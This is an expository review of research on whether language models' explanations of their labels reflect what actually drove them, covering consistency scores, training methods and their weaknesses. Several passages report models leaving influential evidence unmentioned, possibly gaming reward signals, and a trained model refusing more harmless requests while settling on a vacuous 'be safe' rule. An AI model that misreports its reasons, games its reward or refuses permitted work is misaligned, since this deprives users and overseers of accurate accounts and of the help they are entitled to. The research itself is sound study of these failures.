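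Models seldom write an explanation that argues for a different label, so this obvious warning sign is rarely available. In *READER*, the explanation supported the detector's verdict in every example that the researchers checked. *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) reports that a model grading language learners' speech almost never combined a positive grade with a negative explanation, or the reverse. Yet the explanations matched the model's grades better than they matched the speech, since for weaker speakers they were often neutral where human graders had given negative marks.

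Some of that model's explanations hint at the source of a problem. One describes a slight error in the "second letter" of a word a speaker said, although listeners hear sounds, not letters. The researchers suspect the model was relying on spelling.

Explanations conflict with the evidence more often than with the label. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 70B predict whether a language has a certain feature, such as a particular kind of consonant. The prompt listed whether related and neighbouring languages had the feature, along with other features of the language itself. Five annotators judged whether 180 of the model's explanations were consistent with this evidence.

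At least three of the five annotators found a flaw in 30 explanations, but only four of those 30 labels were wrong. Llama labelled the language Dura correctly, for instance, though its explanation listed the facts that most neighbours lacked the feature and the closest one had it without weighing them against each other. The annotators' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.415, in the version for more than two people), so another five readers might have picked a somewhat different 30.

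Wang and colleagues describe just one case in which Llama's explanation stated what most of the evidence showed but its label went against it. The task was to decide whether Garo, a South Asian language, has implosives (consonants made with an inward movement of air). Four of five related languages and four of five neighbouring ones did not, and the other clues agreed. Llama's explanation stated that the majority was against implosives, but justified the opposite label on the grounds that the languages with implosives are closer. This was only partly true, since the nearest neighbour without implosives was 121 km away and the nearest one with them was 473 km away. The wording also closely follows a sample explanation in the prompt, in which the closest languages outweigh the majority. One case can't show how often such conflicts occur, and this one isn't a clean example of a correct summary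 followed by a contradictory label.

A nearly empty explanation was a better sign that the label was wrong. Wang and colleagues closely examined 60 of Llama's explanations, the 30 flawed ones and 30 in which no annotator had found a flaw. Twelve of the 60 said only "Insufficient direct evidence". Four of those twelve had wrong labels, compared with one of the other 48, and these four were the only flawed explanations with wrong labels.

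Llama's own confidence rating was an even better guide to which labels were wrong. Llama had rated its confidence in every label as low, medium or high. The published accuracies imply that 13 of the 180 labels were wrong. Ten of those 13 were among the 28 labels with low confidence, and none was among the 73 with high confidence. The annotators' majority judgement of the explanations flagged 30 labels, including only four of the 13 wrong ones.

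## Do explanations admit the evidence against their own label?

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often a model's explanation includes the evidence against its label. The closest measure compares how well an explanation supports the label with how well it supports the opposite label. Most explanations in the main study fail this test, though probably partly because of how they were scored. The measure also favours one-sided explanations.

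### Omitting, conceding and misusing a word

Suppose a model labels the invented review from earlier ("The plot is dull, but the acting is superb and the ending moving") Positive. Its explanation can treat the word "dull" in three ways:

- Omit it: "The acting is superb and the ending moving."
- Concede it: "Although the plot is dull, the acting is superb and the ending moving."
- Misuse it as support for Positive: "The dull plot, superb acting and moving ending show that the reviewer enjoyed the film."

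The concession shows readers that the review is mixed and why the model still chose Positive. The omission leaves out the evidence that the review is mixed. The misuse is a sign of an error in the explanation or the label. Yet the concession and the misuse both score 2/2 on Patil's coverage of contradicting cues, because the measure counts a word wherever it appears in the explanation.

### The weight of evidence

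Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, require that an explanation of one label not serve equally well for the opposite label. In their example, GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is authentic and also why it is deceptive, and both explanations rely on the reviewer's frequent use of positive language.

Their measure, *PEX* (for prediction-explanation consistency), builds on the *weight of evidence*, a statistical idea that Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, had adapted to explain classifiers. The weight that a piece of evidence e gives to a hypothesis h is

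log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

If people with flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without flu, a fever has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of flu. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the weight is also the amount by which the evidence changes the log of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false.

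In PEX, the explanation is the evidence and the model's label is the hypothesis:

PEX = log [ P(explanation | text, label) / P(explanation | text, opposite label) ].

Both probabilities come from the model. Suppose it would write "uses a lot of positive language" with probability 0.01 whether an experimenter called the hotel review authentic or deceptive. The ratio is then 1 and PEX is 0, so the explanation supports neither label.

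The probability of a whole explanation is hard to estimate and depends on its length, so in their experiments Zhao and Daumé use the other form:

PEX = log odds of the label with the explanation added − log odds without it.

Without an explanation, the model's probability of Positive for the invented review is 0.80, so the odds are 4 to 1. The probabilities in the next table are also invented.

| How the explanation treats "dull" | Contradicting cues mentioned | Probability of Positive with the explanation added | PEX |
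|---|---|---|---|
| Omits it | 0 of 2 | 0.95 | log 19 − log 4 = 1.56 |
| Concedes it | 2 of 2 | 0.88 | log 7.33 − log 4 = 0.61 |
| Misuses it | 2 of 2 | 0.70 | log 2.33 − log 4 = −0.54 |

PEX can thus separate a concession from a misuse, but it gives the omission the highest score. Weights of evidence add up, so the clause "although the plot is dull" contributes its own negative weight, here 0.61 − 1.56 = −0.95. An explanation that presented both sides exactly as the model had weighed them might leave the model's probability at 0.80, for a PEX of 0. A high score therefore shows that an explanation strongly supports the label, not that it gives a balanced account of the text.

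### Most explanations lower the odds of their label

Zhao and Daumé tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Yi-1.5 9B on classifying reviews as truthful or deceptive. One task used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and the other used 2,000 product reviews from Amazon, with half of each set deceptive. The models did little better than guessing at first, so the researchers trained them on labelled reviews until they reached an F1 of 93% to 94%. Each model then explained its classifications, with one GPT-4 explanation for each label as a guide.

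PEX was below zero for 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama 2's and 61.7% of Yi's. Zhao and Daumé call these explanations inconsistent and conclude that they must also be unfaithful.

That conclusion is too strong. A negative score means only that the explanation lowered the odds of the model's label, which the model may still strongly favour. If its confidence falls from 99.9% to 99%, PEX is log 99 − log 999, or −2.3. Classifiers trained this way are often that confident, which leaves far more room for a fall than for a rise. The researchers also trained the models to give a label straight after the review, so an unfamiliar passage in between may lower their confidence whatever it contains. Adding a neutral sentence, such as "The review describes a hotel", would show how much of the fall is unrelated to the reasons given.

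The wording of the prompt affects the scores too. Zhao and Daumé calculated PEX with three versions of the prompt and measured how well the resulting rankings of explanations agreed. They describe the scores as relatively robust, but the lowest rank correlation (Kendall's tau) for Mistral was about 0.27. This means that two explanations are ranked in the same order under both versions of the prompt about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

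One example looks like a real misuse of evidence, but Mistral probably copied the reason from the GPT-4 explanation in its prompt. A guest complains about a cramped room and says that any Holiday Inn Express would be better. Mistral labelled the review truthful and cited the mention of another hotel as a reason, although models often cite comparisons with other hotels as a sign of deception. PEX was −2.7. The GPT-4 explanation also cites an alternative hotel as a sign of truthfulness, in almost the same words.

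### Training on the measure

The researchers next trained the models to write explanations with higher PEX scores. For each review, they sampled 80 explanations, ranked them by score, and paired some from the top with some from the bottom. They then used *direct preference optimization*, which makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring explanation in each pair and less likely to produce the lower-scoring one.

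To check whether this also improved faithfulness, they trained a second copy of each model, the student, to predict the first model's labels. The student learned from 10 or 20 labelled reviews, with or without explanations, then labelled new reviews without seeing explanations for them. The last three columns show the F1 score of its labels against the first model's.

| Reviews and model | Mean PEX before training | Mean PEX after | Student, labels only | Student, explanations from before training | Student, explanations from after |
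|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor, Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| TripAdvisor, Llama 2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| TripAdvisor, Yi | 1.3 | 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Amazon, Mistral | −6.5 | −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Amazon, Llama 2 | −4.4 | −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Amazon, Yi | −1.7 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

PEX rose in every row, though the average stayed below zero in three of them. Zhao and Daumé report improvements of 43.1% to 292.3%, but these percentages are misleading because each is the gain divided by a starting value that can be close to zero. Yi's gain of 3.8 points on TripAdvisor becomes 292%, while Mistral's larger gain of 5.1 points becomes 91%.

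In the hotel example, Mistral's new explanation cited specific details and the guest's annoyance, and PEX rose to 2.0. The excerpt in the paper no longer mentions the other hotel, so training seems to have led Mistral to omit evidence that it had previously misused. The new explanation also opens by stating that the review is truthful, which the old one did not, and the paper's other example of a trained explanation opens by naming its label too. Naming a label is an easy way to raise its probability. Two examples can't show how much of the gain came from this, but recalculating PEX without such openings would.

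The student's results are better evidence that the explanations improved, since its F1 rose in all six rows, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. But because the first model's labels were mostly correct, an explanation that gives the student useful signs of a deceptive review will help it match those labels, whether or not the first model used those signs. The largest gain in F1 also came with the smallest gain in PEX (Yi on Amazon), so the two are at best weakly related.

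### Why consistency is not enough

The argument that consistency is necessary for faithfulness is that a reason the model would give for either label can't explain its choice between them. This applies directly to the two GPT-4 explanations of the hotel review, but less directly to the PEX scores, because the model's input includes the review both times. A faithful explanation that repeats "superb" may leave the odds unchanged if the model has already taken the word into account.

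A high score shows even less, because the model described earlier, which picks a label at random and then quotes the words that fit it best, would score very well.

### Asking for the other side

Researchers have occasionally asked models for evidence against an answer, though seldom in ordinary text classification. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models answer questions by choosing among several people or films, each with a short profile. When told to say which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked, the models gave such a reason in 72.5% of answers, compared with 20.8% without that instruction. Accuracy stayed at about 68%. Under either prompt, about 32% of the specific reasons were false because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing.

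These reasons count against a rival, so they still support the model's own choice. Rastogi tested whether they affected the choice by adding the missing fact to the rejected profile. With three small models and four candidates, the added fact made the models switch to that candidate more often than an unrelated sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26). The result did not clearly replicate with three other models or with six candidates.

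*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) asked three open models of 9 to 14 billion parameters to explain how conflicting or supporting passages affected their certainty about a claim. It then used an insertion test to check whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's uncertainty. When the models received only this request, the correlation between a word's influence and its mention was slightly negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, between −0.03 and −0.13, so the explanations were a little less likely to mention influential words than other words.

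Next, Sun and colleagues extracted pairs of agreeing and conflicting passages from the model's attention and put the three strongest pairs in the prompt. This raised the correlations to between 0 and 0.089, and to at most 0.102 when they also steered the model's attention towards those passages. Even then, the explanations mentioned at most 44% of the supplied pairs. So asking for both sides does not ensure that an explanation names the words that matter, and supplying those words helps only partly.

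An explanation can also name the evidence on both sides without weighing it, as the Dura explanation in Wang and colleagues' study showed. A useful concession has to explain why the evidence for the label outweighed the evidence against it.

### When leaving something out is a fault

People also leave things out when they explain. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, citing a survey of more than 250 papers on human explanation, say that an explanation should include only the most relevant facts. By that principle, a model that names two words of praise and leaves out a mild complaint is explaining much as a person would. Such an explanation is enough for someone who only wants to know why a review was labelled Positive.

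It isn't enough for someone who has to decide whether the label is safe to use. That person needs an explanation with what Sun calls *utility*, meaning that it helps people reach a goal such as a better decision. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured utility by having 80 online participants, in five groups of 16, judge whether difficult claims were true. One group read GPT-3.5's verdict with its explanation. Another read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

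| What participants saw | Their accuracy where GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Their accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Verdict with one-sided explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Explanations for both sides | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |

One-sided explanations made people less accurate than guessing when the verdict was wrong. Explanations for both sides prevented this by raising accuracy on those claims by 21 percentage points, but they lowered accuracy by 14 points when the verdict was right. If these rates held for any model, one-sided explanations would give more correct judgements overall whenever the model was right more than 60% of the time, the point at which the two effects cancel (0.14 × 0.6 = 0.21 × 0.4). GPT-3.5 was right on 78% of the claims. At that accuracy, two-sided explanations would be preferable only where accepting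 a wrong label does more harm than rejecting a right one.

The group that read both sides did not see the verdict, which may explain some of its lower accuracy. Prompting a model to argue each side separately can also produce false evidence. When Si and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to support the false claim that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins, its output repeated the claim, although he ranked fifth. A single explanation that gives the label and the strongest objection to it might avoid both problems, but they did not test one.

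Participants who rejected a wrong one-sided explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7% of these cases). For example, GPT-3.5 called a claim about a burial false but gave facts that confirmed it. Training for higher PEX could remove such contradictions from explanations of wrong labels as well as right ones. Readers would then see fewer signs of an error and might be less likely to check the source. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), a fact-checking study, found that people consulted the evidence less when they had an explanation, but turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

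An explanation can be selective without favouring one side. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also want an explanation to justify why the model rejected each alternative. When there is too much evidence to show, they suggest keeping the pieces with the largest weights, whether positive or negative. In the invented review, deleting "dull" changes the model's probability most and deleting "superb" changes it second most, so a two-word explanation chosen this way would name those two. It would be as short as one that named "superb" and "moving", and it would show the reader that the review was mixed.

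## Can training bring stated reasons closer to the words that matter?

Training can raise a model's scores on the removal and insertion tests, in one experiment from near zero to 0.66. The gains are mostly smaller on unfamiliar tasks, and in another experiment some labels became much less accurate even though the researchers had trained only the explanations. Zhao and Daumé's training, described earlier, favoured explanations that raised the odds of the label. The two main methods below instead favour explanations that name words with a measured effect on the label.

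### Teaching a model to name its most influential word

Nobody can write a faithful explanation in advance, because it depends on what the particular model does. The researchers behind *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* therefore built approximate ones by occlusion, replacing each word in turn with a marker for missing text. In "I hate waking up early", the label's probability might fall furthest without "hate". They then turned that word into an explanation in one of three styles:

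- Attribution gives the word itself, "hate".
- Redaction gives the text with the word blanked out.
- Counterfactual gives the text with another word in its place, chosen to change the label, as in "I love waking up early".

They did this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an instruction-following version of Llama 2. The texts were tweets labelled for sentiment, AG News headlines, and sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI. Each model trained on about 50,000 explanations in one style, plus 10,000 of its original training examples to preserve its other skills. The training scored only the explanation, not the label before it.

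The researchers tested the models much as Madsen and colleagues had. They edited new texts as the explanations indicated and counted how often the label changed. The table shows the share of labels that changed for the larger model, before and after training on the same style and task.

| Style | Tweets | SNLI | AG News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
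| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

The share rose in 15 of 18 cases across both sizes. Training on correct labels instead of explanations seldom raised it and often lowered it.

A score of 25.5% on tweets looks poor, but a one-word explanation can't score much higher. With two labels, a deletion changes the label once the label's probability drops below one half. If any single deletion does that, the one with the largest drop does too, so the explanations built by occlusion are the best possible one-word lists. Even these changed only 30.4% of the larger model's labels and 34.2% of the smaller one's, on a sample of 1,000 tweets. After training, the models reached 25.5% and 30.0% on new tweets, which is most of the way to the maximum. (The maximum may itself have moved, since training changes the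 classifier.)

The figures for redaction and counterfactuals are less reliable. The researchers discarded explanations that broke the format, and the larger model broke it most of the time before training. On tweets, they could score 1,291 of 5,000 redactions before training and 4,719 after, so the two percentages describe largely different tweets. For attribution, they could score 4,618 before and 4,964 after, so that comparison is much more reliable.

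### How far the gains carry over

Attribution training also carried over best. When the larger model could list any number of words, its lists changed 43.5% of the labels on tweets, up from 23.4% before training. Longer lists change more labels, but the attribution-trained models also did better when the researchers compared lists of equal length. The other two styles showed no consistent gain in that comparison.

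After attribution training on tweets, the larger model's score rose by 7.2 percentage points on SNLI and 4.4 on AG News, two tasks it had not been trained to explain. Redaction and counterfactual training did not reliably help on other tasks.

The researchers also found gains across styles. On tweets, a model that had learned to name the decisive word got better at blanking words out (redaction) and at replacing them (counterfactuals). The gain in replacing words would be notable, because the model has to find something that favours the opposite label. The counterfactual result on tweets deserves more weight because it rests on 1,069 usable outputs, while the model's redaction score comes from only 175 of 5,000 tweets and the corresponding score on AG News comes from a single headline.

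### Rewarding a mention only when the word had an effect

Cheah and colleagues train free-text explanations, using the insertion test as the source of the reward. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Take the earlier case in which inserting "supposedly" changes the label of the invented review from Positive to Negative. As a training example, it works like this:

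1. Before training starts, the model labels the review with and without "supposedly". The labels differ, so the word counts as influential.
2. During training, the model receives the altered review together with the label Negative, and writes 16 explanations.
3. A program searches each explanation for "supposedly" or a related form. Because the word changed the label, an explanation that mentions it earns 1 and any other earns 0. Had the label stayed the same, the rewards would be the other way round.
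4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four of the 16 explanations mention the word, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The four get an advantage of 1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58, so the algorithm adjusts the model to make explanations like those four more likely. If all 16 mention the word, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that example.

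The insertion had changed the label in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned the inserted word would average only 0.5.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. In a second version of the experiment, they replaced the random word with somebody's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The opinion always favoured a wrong answer. They tested the models on new questions from the same datasets and on two datasets not used in training, ComVE and StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge questions). The scores are phi-CCT, the correlation between an insertion's effect and whether the explanation mentions it.

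| Insertion and model | Same datasets, before | Same datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random words, Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Opinions, Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Opinions, Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

For random words, which are closer than opinions to ordinary text classification, the gains barely carry over to the new datasets. Both final scores are below 0.1, with a margin of error of about 0.07. The 0.691 that Cheah and colleagues highlight is for the opinions.

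Opinions are probably easier than random adverbs because an opinion names an answer and an adverb doesn't. When an opinion changes the label, the new label is usually the answer the opinion names. A model could therefore do well by mentioning the opinion whenever it agrees with the label, even with no information about what influenced the model. This rule would work equally well on a new dataset because the wording of the opinions stays the same.

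Some of the sample explanations fit this account. One from the trained Qwen gives reasons why a sentence pair leaves the question open, then ends with "The colleague's answer of C is correct." That counts as a mention, but it doesn't acknowledge that the colleague influenced the answer. But the rule can't explain every sample. In another, a family's opinion agreed with the label but hadn't changed it, and both trained models' explanations correctly left it out.

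Cheah and colleagues also report that training Llama on random words improved its score on opinions to 0.178. They argue that it may have learned a general link between influence and disclosure, since random words offer no template to memorise. But their results table lists 0.178 for the reverse case, a model trained on opinions and tested on random words. For the model trained on random words and tested on opinions, the table lists 0.057, compared with 0.038 before training. If the table is right, the 0.178 score doesn't support their argument.

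They did not measure whether training affected accuracy, but they checked for two ways of gaming the reward. The explanations did not copy noticeably more of the prompt, but they became shorter, especially when they left out the inserted text.

### Labels from a known rule

With natural text, an experimenter never knows exactly how much a word should count. "Superb" and "moving" can stand in for each other, annotators can mislabel a review, and a model can paraphrase. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, avoided these problems by generating the labels from a rule. They chose eight random weights w and gave each list of eight numbers x the label 1 if

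w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ > 0,

and 0 otherwise. This is a logistic regression, so each input's contribution is exactly its weight times its value. A correct explanation writes out the eight products, keeps a running total and ends with the label. In one example the first two products are −1.2465 and −2.9536, for a total of −4.2001, and anyone can check each step.

Cahlik and colleagues trained five open models on 2,000 inputs to respond to "ANSWER" with only the label and to "EXPLAIN" with the full calculation. Each model wrote its answer and explanation without seeing the other. In another version, the model first wrote the intermediate results in compressed form and could use them for both the answer and the explanation. They repeated this with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons leading to a label. Each row below covers 200 test inputs.

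| Rule and model | Reasoning first | Answers right | Explanations right | The two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Mistral 7B | no | 55.5% | 100% | 55.5% |
| Logistic regression, Mistral 7B | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression, Llama 3 8B | no | 64.0% | 99.0% | 63.0% |
| Logistic regression, Llama 3 8B | yes | 89.0% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Decision tree, Llama 3 8B | no | 47.5% | 98.5% | 48.0% |
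| Decision tree, Llama 3 8B | yes | 74.5% | 74.5% | 100% |

When Mistral answers without reasoning first, its explanations are always right, but its answers are little better than chance. It can work through the calculation step by step in the explanation, whereas it has to produce the answer at once. The explanation therefore describes the rule behind the data perfectly without being reliable evidence of how the model answered. With film reviews, an experimenter who compared explanations only with a reference classifier could easily mistake this accuracy for faithfulness.

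When Cahlik and colleagues trained separate copies of two models only to answer, Mistral 7B was right 83% of the time and Mistral NeMo 89%. Learning both tasks together, with the same amount of data, seems to have made the one-step answer harder to learn, which would explain the near-chance answers.

When the model writes its reasoning first, its answers and explanations are wrong on the same inputs. On the decision tree, Llama's answers and explanations were each wrong 25.5% of the time. If those errors were unrelated, the answer and explanation would be both right or both wrong on 62% of the inputs (0.745² + 0.255²). Instead, this happened on every input. Cahlik and colleagues also reversed some of the decisions in the written reasoning, and nearly all of these changes carried over into both the answer and the explanation. This is good evidence that the model copies from the reasoning.

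It is weaker evidence that every step in the explanation mattered. The reasoning sequence ends with the label, so the model could produce its answer by copying that last item and its explanation by copying the whole sequence. Reversing an early comparison while leaving the final label unchanged would show whether the answer depends on the earlier steps.

A known rule also describes only what the model was supposed to learn. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) estimated what the model had actually learned. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from examples of these decision-makers' choices but never saw the weights. The researchers then estimated each model's weights from new choices it made, and asked it in separate conversations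 what weights it was using.

Reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the match. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights of half the decision-makers, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

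### Learning the test, or changing the decisions

A rising score may instead mean that the model has learned what the test rewards, or that training has changed its decisions to fit its explanations.

In the Tulu-2 experiments, training and testing both replaced words with the same marker. To check whether the models had learned a fixed trick, the researchers listed the words that appeared most often in successful explanations. After training on tweets, the larger model's lists included words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines. This rules out a memorised list of words, but the model could still have learned to pick whichever word best suits the label, which would produce the same lists.

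The decisions also clearly changed. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* reports no significant drop in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with its figures. After attribution training, the larger model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on AG News and from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI. A less stable classifier may change its label after almost any deletion, and that alone would raise the score. Deleting random words before and after training would have shown how much this contributed. Instability can't fully explain the higher scores, because on tweets accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8% and the score still nearly doubled. The smaller model lost about as much accuracy on AG News as the larger one, yet its score there fell.

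For the insertion method, the test score is essentially the reward applied to new questions. A more independent check is asking the trained models directly whether an insertion changed their label. The reward had not covered this, and they became modestly better at it. Training on that direct question raised Qwen's correlation on random words from 0.239 to 0.552, but models trained this way still left influential words out of their explanations, often claiming that the word had no effect, so detecting an influence and reporting it are evidently separate skills.

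It is unclear which model's decisions the final scores describe. Cheah and colleagues write in one place that they evaluate explanations against the trained model's current decisions, and in another that they use the original model's. The samples suggest they used the original model's, since the trained and untrained versions explain the same labels. In one sample, the trained Llama has to explain answer B but writes that "the most logical answer is actually A". If the scores do use the original labels, training can't have inflated the scores by changing the decisions. But the scores would then measure how well the trained model explains the original model's labels, while a user needs explanations of the trained model's own decisions.

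Plunkett and colleagues have better evidence on both points. They also tested the models on 100 new decision-makers whose preferences had not been set by training, and estimated the weights from the models' earlier choices. The correlation between those weights and the reports rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. A change in how the models choose can't explain the rise, because they made those choices before learning to report. The models may still have learned to guess better what such a decision-maker would want. Having a different model guess the same weights would test that. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect at all.

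In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B state rules for when it refuses a request, and used a jury of Llama-based judges to reward agreement between the rules and its responses. They trained only the rules in one version and only the responses in another, with a penalty to limit drift in whichever was not being trained. As an outside check, Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 new requests, with and without reading the rule.

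The reward rose in both versions, but the outside check improved only when the rules were trained. Training the rules raised the normalised gain (the share of the possible improvement in prediction) from −0.09 to 0.81, while training the responses lowered it to −0.29, meaning Gemini predicted better without the rule. Training the responses reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 15% to 0.5%, but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within about two points in every version.

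Pres and colleagues also report that when they trained the model on the reward without extra constraints, it tended to settle on the rule "be safe" for every kind of request. Almost any response can be made to agree with that rule, so nobody can use it to predict the model's next response.
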